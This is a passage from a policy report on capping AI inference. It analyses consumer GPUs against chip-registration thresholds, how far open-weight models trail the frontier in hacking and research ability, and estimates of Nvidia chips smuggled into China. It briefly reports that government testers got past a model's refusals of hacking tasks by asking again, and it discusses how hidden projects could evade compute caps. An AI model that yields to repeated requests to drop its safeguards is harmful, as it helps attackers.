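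At MIRI's ratio of three to ten cards per H100, 170 million gaming cards are equivalent to between 17 million and 57 million H100s. If the world's stock of AI accelerators reaches 57 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, gaming PCs would in theory have between 30 and 100 per cent as much capacity. The lower end is more plausible, because many buyers choose cheap cards and keep them for years.

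Very little of this could run a useful automated researcher, because the cards have too little memory. Common gaming cards have between 8 and 16 GB. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB, enough at 4 bits for a model of perhaps 50 billion parameters and its working memory. No gaming card comes close to holding a leading open model, and a terabyte of weights would fill more than thirty RTX 5090s. A card with 24 GB can hold a much smaller model, of about 30 billion parameters, at 4 bits. If a model of that size is useful, 3 per cent of cards have that much memory, and each is worth a third of an H100, those cards add up to 1.7 million H100e.

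Unlike gaming cards, some desktop computers have a lot of memory but modest speed. Their main and graphics processors share one large memory. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 GB, enough for about 900 billion parameters at 4 bits, but it has only a few hundredths of an H100's arithmetic speed. Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, so any estimate of the total is a guess. A million such machines would add only 30,000 to 60,000 H100e, but each could run a large model by itself, though slowly. The H100e count therefore understates what these machines can do, though it overstates what gaming cards can do.

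| Consumer hardware | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All desktop graphics cards in use | 170 million | 17 to 57 million |
| Cards with 24 GB or more, if 3 per cent | 5 million | 1.7 million |
| Large-memory desktops, if there are a million | 1 million | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Cards one owner may keep together unregistered | 48 to 160 | 16 |

The last row matters most for a cap, because the rest of the hardware belongs to millions of people and no single project can use it. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware made for other purposes if someone could effectively repurpose it for AI, so 48 fast gaming cards in one building would reach the line. A strict reading would include a large internet café. A buyer who took one per cent of a quarter's shipments would have 112,000 cards, or between 11,000 and 37,000 H100e. Housing and powering them would take a data centre so large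 that Scher and colleagues expect governments to find it on the first day.

A project could instead try to borrow cards that stay in people's homes, but a large model would have to be split among many of them. Suppose 32 volunteers each hold one part of a terabyte-sized model, and sending intermediate results from one home to the next takes 20 milliseconds. Every token must pass through all 32 homes, which takes at least 0.64 seconds, so each copy writes fewer than two tokens per second. The network could serve many copies at once, but each would work at about a thirtieth of the speed assumed for an ordinary agent. Small models avoid this delay because they fit on one card. A large number of them might be useful for simple, repetitive tasks, but they seem a poor substitute for a few hundred H100s in one place.

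Little research on verification has examined consumer hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer cards could be used to break such an agreement.

### The dispute over the line

When MIRI published the draft, one reader objected online that 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5×10²⁶ operations, which the reader calculated would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years. No run of that size had yet caused a catastrophe, so the reader thought it would be enough if an unregistered cluster needed about 50 years to match one. After allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods, the reader arrived at a limit of about 64 chips.

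The drafters replied that the disagreement came mostly from the starting figure. They want to keep unregistered clusters from reaching 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the reader's figure. They added that the calculation should assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. With that correction, the reader's 50-year standard gives 32 chips rather than 64. Another reader doubted the allowance for better methods, since the past 50 years had brought far more than a tenfold improvement.

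To keep covering the same capabilities, the 16-chip limit would have to fall as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would drop from 16 H100e to about five after one year and to 0.6 after three. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would bring it down to the level of a gaming card within twelve months. The draft bans research into better methods partly to avoid this. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

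*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could get around the line by combining clusters too small to register into one large training run. The paper recommends a registration threshold for memory as well as for speed. Adding memory would also make the threshold better suited to an inference cap, because memory determines which models a cluster can hold.

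Most of this argument is about how long training would take, but inference involves no such wait. An unregistered cluster can run a finished model the day its owner downloads it. Raising the line from 16 to 64 chips would quadruple the number of copies such a cluster could run, and lowering it to eight, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would halve it. Even a limit of eight would not keep large models out. At 4 bits, a trillion-parameter model fits on seven H100s or on two GB300s, which count as only five H100e. The line would therefore have to be below five H100e to exclude every trillion-parameter model, and Scher and colleagues already doubt that inspectors could find so few chips.

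## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

An operator with unregistered chips still needs a capable model to run on them, and several companies release their models' weights for free. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model used for the earlier counts of agents per chip, was released as a preview in April. Both are less capable than the best closed models. How much they weaken an inference cap depends on the size of that gap and on whether it would last once the cap was in force.

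### The models and what they need

According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 9.7×10²⁴ operations. This is nearly ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, but just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

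GLM-5.2 is less than half the size, with 753 billion parameters according to its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 753 GB. The card lists a standard Dell server with H200 chips as suitable, and eight H200s hold 1,128 GB. At 4 bits, the weights would just fit on five H100s, far below the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists both models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the licence notice with it.

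Zhipu's own table shows GLM-5.2 close to the leading American models at coding. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks a model to fix reported faults in real software, it scored 62.1, between GPT-5.5's 58.6 and Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. The gaps were mostly wider on longer software tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 13 on SWE-Marathon, compared with 26 for Opus 4.8 and 12 for GPT-5.5, and 46.2 on DeepSWE, compared with 70 for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2, scoring 55.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 8 on DeepSWE.

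Developers choose which benchmarks to report, which can make a model look better than it is. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had picked before seeing any results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two assessments differ most on tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. V4 Pro solved 74 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of coding tasks, against 81 per cent for GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

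To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gave each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chose the values that best fit the results under this formula:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's published scale, each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high as V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

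Newer downloads have since overtaken both models. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At 4 bits they fill 1,400 GB, more than sixteen H100s can hold, although six GB300s, which count as only 15 H100e, would be enough. American companies had fallen far behind until Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. Without that model and one from the start-up Reflection, writes Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. By 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open models and Amazon's two-day-old Ergo led the American ones, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight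 Models?*

### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had put it at six to ten months.

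AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, ranging from tasks suited to a technically minded novice to tasks that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran longer exercises on simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model that already has a foothold in a company's network must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

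On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises and cannot tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

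The open models cost less to run than Opus. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

Neither open model had matched the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would. Kimi K3 partly closed the gap within weeks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack once in ten tries. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control in about half the cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

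### From hacking to research

An inference cap is mainly about AI research, and AISI warns against generalizing from its results to other abilities. A hacking exercise shows fairly quickly whether an attack has worked. A research experiment may run for days and end ambiguously, and someone has to decide beforehand whether to use chips on it.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that the two skills can improve separately. Its gains over GLM-5.2 come entirely from post-training. According to the developer's scores in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, its result on the Chrome test more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4. Its score on PostTrainBench, in which an agent runs experiments to improve another model, rose by only about a quarter, from 31.7 to 39.8.

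PostTrainBench is the most direct measure of research ability with scores for these models. The benchmark's team tested GLM-5.2, which is free to download, for the June release. It scored 34.3, behind Opus 4.8 at 37.2 but ahead of two leading American companies' models, GPT-5.5 at 28.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.6. The exact order should be read with caution, because Zhipu's June and August tables differ by almost three points for GLM-5.2, about the same as its gap to Opus. The test also covers only one stage of building a model, and the agent does not have to come up with the research question.

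METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can finish by themselves, found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about level with the frontier of late 2024. Its tests include research-engineering problems but pool them with ordinary software tasks, so the result is not a pure measure of research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and got an average lag of 4.4 months.

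Broader estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) found that the gap on a popular index of general ability had been shrinking steadily, and that a straight line through it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index built for comparisons over time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once the leading models score near the top of an old test, they have little room to extend their lead on it.

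| Source | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 5 to more than 7 |
| DeepSeek-AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 |
| Mozilla | Best open models | Length of software task | 4.4 |
| Dborin | Best open models | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 at release, 3 in December |

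All of these compare open models with closed ones already available to the public. As Raschka points out, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company would use those private models for its own research, so the lag that matters for a cap is probably somewhat longer than the table shows.

### Why a release is permanent

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, ban a customer or switch the model off. AISI counts these options as permanently lost once the weights are public, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. The refusals that developers train into a model don't offer much protection either. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times, without retraining the model.

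Licences do little to restrict the use of released weights. Lambert describes several recent models with stricter terms than the MIT licence. A company that sells access to Kimi K3, for instance, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. But TechInformed reports that the conditions do not apply to internal use, and a secret research project is internal use. Google's terms for older Gemma models reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but that seems hard to enforce on a machine with no internet connection.

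An open-weight model can also improve after its release. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Zhipu made its improvements in the two months between them to weights that anyone could already download. Outside groups could also train those weights further, though with less data and probably less skill. A regulator who tests a model on the day of its release therefore can't tell how much better people who download it might make it. MIRI's draft tries to address this with a separate limit on post-training, but enforcing that limit also depends on someone detecting the chips.

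### What a cap can still reach

Many users of large open models pay a hosting company to run the model for them, and these companies are easy to find. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A regulator could require hosts to register, meter their customers' use and limit heavy users, with much the same tools that Ansari catalogued for closed models. A customer could avoid these controls by renting chips and installing the model themselves, which is how CAISI ran its tests of V4 Pro. The cloud company would then know who was renting the chips, but not necessarily what the model was doing.

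Governments could also ban new open-weight releases. Mozilla notes that Washington debated such a ban over the summer and decided against it. An American ban alone would achieve little at present, because the best American open-weight model is about six months behind the frontier and the best Chinese one is about three months behind. If China joined the ban, the capability of publicly available models would stay at its current level. The ban could not recall models already released, so each release before it takes effect raises that level permanently.

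Such a ban would need a criterion for which models it covers, and training compute is a poor one. V4 Pro's main training run falls just short of the EU's threshold, and GLM-5.3 involved no new base model. Regulators would do better to test what a model can do before its developer publishes it, although this takes longer and leaves more room for argument.

### If the frontier stands still

An effective cap would slow the leading companies. It would also slow open models if their developers were under the same cap, but those developers might not be covered if China stays out or someone defects.

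By Mozilla's figures, the best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models do, a gap of 0.8 doublings. Task length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If closed models stopped improving and open models kept up their pace, open models would catch up in roughly three months. Closing the lag CAISI reports would take about eight months at the frontier's pace so far.

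During such a freeze, the difference in scores would be a better measure of the gap than the number of days open models are behind. Raschka's measure counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score, so it grows by a day for each day without a better open release. An open model that matched the frozen frontier seven months into the freeze would count as seven months behind, even though no model scored higher.

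Whether open models could keep up their pace depends partly on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many problems, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is usually far cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much open developers rely on it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and says Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation. Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which would leave fewer good answers to copy.

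Under a freeze, open developers would have no new closed models to distil, but they could keep training on the output of any still on sale. The AI Futures Project's 70 per cent floor on customer inference would keep plenty of that output available. Distillation could therefore bring an open model most of the way to the frozen frontier. Beyond that point it would help much less, and open developers would have to find improvements themselves.

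They can already do so without a stronger teacher. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each partly by trial and error, and then distils them all into a single model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a more ambitious version in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). A developer lets a model reason at great length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra reasoning, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Starting from random play, it took three days to reach the point where it beat, by 100 games to nil, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Most research lacks the clear result that a game of Go has, however, and Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made the method work for language models. The method also uses a lot of inference,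 so a developer short of chips could not get far with it.

If open-weight models catch up with closed ones, they would undercut the AI Futures Project's proposed rule that companies wait nine months after a model is finished before using it for research. In December 2026, the rule would allow only models finished by early March. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matches a closed model released in September. Unless the rule also covered open models, a company that obeyed it would be doing research with a weaker model than its unregulated competitors.

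### Whether heavier inference makes weights matter less

Ord also gives a reason to worry less about open or stolen weights. He considers a future in which trained models stop improving much and companies get better results by letting them reason a hundred times longer. Free weights would then save the user little, because nearly all the cost would lie in running the model, and the same chips could serve only a hundredth as many copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), his first version of the argument, stated that this would lower the importance of open weights, a claim he had qualified with "somewhat" by October.

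The effect could be large for a cap on automated research. A stock of H200s worth 100,000 H100e runs about 140,000 agents on V4 Pro. If each agent had to reason a hundred times as long to be useful, the stock would do the work of 1,400 agents, and the owner of sixteen chips would go from 22 agents to less than a quarter of one. Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a chemical weapon, because they can use a lot of compute on each. A software explosion requires many tasks, so the exception probably helps a hidden research project less than it helps a terrorist.

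The argument is weaker if the inference needed for a given task keeps falling, and some evidence suggests that it does. On Zhipu's private coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 23.4 per cent of tasks using about 96,000 tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 solved 31.4 per cent using about 50,000. Because both have the same base model, each token should take about the same compute to produce, so GLM-5.3 did better with roughly half the compute. The compute and memory needed per token in long sessions are also falling. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as the company's previous model and a tenth of the working memory.

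Prices are harder to interpret, though they appear to show a far steeper fall. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a list-price cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, a 45-fold drop in five months. The same comparison between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 gives only a factor of 2.5. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found it between 53 per cent cheaper and 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. Much of the 45-fold drop probably reflects what Anthropic charges rather than gains in efficiency. List prices also include the provider's margin, which an operator with its own chips does not pay.

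Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles every six months, which gives a rough idea of how long the protection Ord describes would last. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold increase in the inference a task requires in about 20 months, and a hundredfold increase in a little over three years. That would give a government useful time to find chips. But each new level of ability is protected only while it is new, and a hidden project does not need the newest level if an older one is good enough to do research.

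### Chips instead of downloads

If the main expense is running a model, a government has good reason to control chips rather than model files. A terabyte of weights fits on a cheap disk and can be copied repeatedly without loss. Only a few companies make advanced chips, which can't be copied the way files can, and running large numbers of them requires buildings and power. Controls on chips would also let universities and small companies keep using open models for ordinary work, and would apply equally to open, stolen and home-made models.

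Inference caps work better against large projects than small ones. A complete attempt at AISI's network attack costs $1.19 with V4 Pro, and no plausible limit on chips would prevent a purchase that small. Against misuse of this kind, the decision to publish the weights matters far more than anything a government does afterwards. A research project that uses a hundred thousand agents is a better target because it needs a data centre. A project with a few dozen or a few hundred agents falls between the two, and could use chips that inspectors would struggle to find.

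Inference is easier than training to spread over many sites, so Ord expects data-centre monitoring and export controls on chips to become less effective as AI relies more on inference. But the same shift also makes chips more valuable to control.

Open models also change who could take part in a software explosion. A scenario about one leading company and its closest rival assumes that nobody else has a model capable of useful research. With open models three to eight months behind, that assumption would fail soon after the leaders reached that capability, unless they were pulling away very fast by then. Others would still need chips, but much of the world's AI compute already belongs to organizations outside the top laboratories, and they can all download the same model on the same day.

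## Smuggled accelerators in China

Many of the organizations that could download such a model are in China, where US export restrictions have made the best accelerators hard to buy legally since October 2022. Smugglers have made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time, roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had, and about a third of the AI compute inside China. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

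These figures cover only chips physically in China. They exclude compute that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, a practice American rules generally allow.

### Counting at both ends

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate starts from the market for banned chips inside China. Since every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and later reaches a user in China, both estimates measure the same flow and should roughly agree.

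To estimate diversion, the researchers listed allegations from court documents and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. This total needs to be adjusted down because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, but also adjusted up by a large amount because much smuggling never comes to light.

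smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is true and arrived ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI calculated this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the spread of results. The detection rate affects the result most. The report's main text gives a median rate of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note puts the upper end at 60. In choosing these figures, Epoch AI relied on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, 33 per cent. Rates for some other illicit trades are lower, but catching one repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments.

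A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this number. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged compute. The model assumes that 50 to 100 per cent of the Supermicro chips and 0 to 100 per cent of the Megaspeed chips reached China. Taking the midpoint of each range reduces the total from 282,000 H100e to about 191,000. Applying the model's median discount for inaccurate reporting, 20 per cent, reduces it further to 153,000.

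| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for the diversion side, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The top and bottom rows of the table nearly reproduce that interval, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. At 80 per cent detection, the total falls below the sum of the allegations, because the discounts for doubtful cases outweigh the increase for undetected cases.

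The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips, though their reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters gave fewer counts. It puts each dealer's annual sales between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Seventy-five dealers with annual sales of 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would together sell 120,000 chips a year.

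The model adjusts this product in two ways. It raises the ceiling on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when Washington had stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The *Financial Times* reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. The model also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and scales up the total to include the rest. The result is a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because some simulations draw both many dealers and large sales.

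### Why the blend is narrower

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because its cases come with specific quantities. An extreme draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other, so the averages vary less. The top of the combined interval is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about nine times for diversion and ten times for resale. Averaging also raises the median because both distributions have long upper tails, which is why the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the higher of the two estimates.

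The narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent, and they aren't entirely. Five cases appear in both lists, and the chips that the *Financial Times* traced to Chinese dealers in mid-2025, about 44,000 H100e, may include some of those in the Supermicro servers. If the simulation had picked one side at random for each draw instead of averaging, the interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million. That wider range seems a safer guide to what outsiders know.

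### Two earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two channels, small purchases from resellers and large orders by cloud companies, and extrapolated from known cases. At the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 6 per cent of the inference capacity that China acquired that year and 10 per cent of the training capacity.

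*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adopts the figure for 2024 and adds a simulation for 2025. It estimates a total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The 2025 simulation had a median of 240,000 before news of the Supermicro case broke. Including that one case raised the median by 30 per cent, to 312,000.

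| Estimate | 2024 chips | 2024 H100e | 2025 chips | 2025 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the figure above | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in chips because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, an older type worth roughly a third of an H100 each, while Epoch AI assumes a smaller share. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half the chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, which gives an average of 1.7 H100e per chip compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's simulation. The evidence supports a large share of Blackwells. The *Financial Times* found they were the most sought-after and most widely available type, and the two largest cases involve them.

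The three medians lie within each other's intervals, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate largely on the CNAS method, and all three rely on much the same newspaper investigations. A shared mistake about undetected smuggling would affect all of them.

The smuggled share of China's compute also depends on whether the total includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about a million rented this way. Smuggled chips make up 16 per cent of that total, but 25 per cent of the compute inside China.

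### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer, make up half of the alleged total. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged one of the company's co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. The release gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

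Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same average price, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100e, so the most specific allegation covers about a fifth of the compute in the case. The indictment also alleges that the buyer couldn't have housed so many servers and that most of them went to China, which is why the model counts at least half.

No trial has tested these figures. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro or its other executives in the case, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The broker signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026), and *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case* (Holloway, 2026) reported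 a guilty plea in October. An admission by a participant makes the scheme's existence hard to doubt, but it doesn't establish how many servers arrived.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI enters the missing 50,000 in its model as 111,000 H100e. This gap is much weaker evidence of smuggling than an indictment, because the chips could be in storage, in transit or with a lawful buyer, so the model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

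Official suspicion of Megaspeed has since grown. The American government has confirmed an investigation into possible export violations, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The article also reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of false declarations by the former chief executive, while inquiries into the company and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). In late November the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which bars it from buying American technology without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department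 cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not state that any occurred.

Prosecutors went further on 8 December, alleging that the Supermicro defendants and a Chinese electronics executive diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, believes this is the first time American law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling, and notes that the charges don't accuse Nvidia of direct involvement. Two of the three defendants are at large, leaving only Liaw within the court's reach, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

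The new indictment suggests that the estimate may count some chips twice or leave others out. In April, Epoch AI treated the cases as separate, partly because Megaspeed's known suppliers were Nvidia and a server maker other than Supermicro. If Supermicro servers also went to Megaspeed, there may be some overlap between the cases. Farrell describes one alleged order for more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips. If each had eight Blackwells, 1,000 servers would equal 20,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of the alleged total. But the buyer was a different company from the one that spent $2.5 billion, so these servers may equally be missing from the list.

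The indictment also makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips ended up in China. If all of them did, the simplified calculation at 25 per cent detection gives about 790,000 H100e instead of 610,000. If instead all of them were also in the Supermicro total, it gives about 435,000. Both figures are well within the published interval.

Court findings and defendants' admissions of quantity support very little of the alleged volume. Epoch AI cites a plea deal as evidence that the chips arrived in one case, involving a company called Hao Global. That case covers 1,776 chips, or 0.6 per cent of the 282,000 H100e.

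### Whether the trade has slowed

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Later investigations show that the trade continued, but give little idea of its size. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, to China and Hong Kong through three other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. That is about 0.5 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its figures are minimums, and are better evidence of the variety of buyers than of the total volume.

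Other prosecutions vary widely in scale. Gerut describes a Florida case in which, according to prosecutors, 400 A100s reached China before agents stopped two further shipments. In another case, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million and then 500 more, but neither purchase went through. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews five federal prosecutions, including one with an inspection that involved 2,107 servers. The number of cases is weak evidence of whether smuggling is growing, since more prosecutions could reflect more smuggling or better policing.

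The United States has loosened some rules on legal sales, which ought to reduce demand for smuggled chips, but there is little evidence that it has. When the United States allowed H20 exports again in July 2025, interest in the grey market seemed to fall at first. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered. The university purchases that C4ADS found all date from July 2025 or later, so legal sales did not end the trade. The H20 is a poor substitute for a Blackwell. It has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of an H200, although its fast memory makes it much better at inference than that suggests. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese orders for the H200 were still waiting for approval in the spring of 2026.

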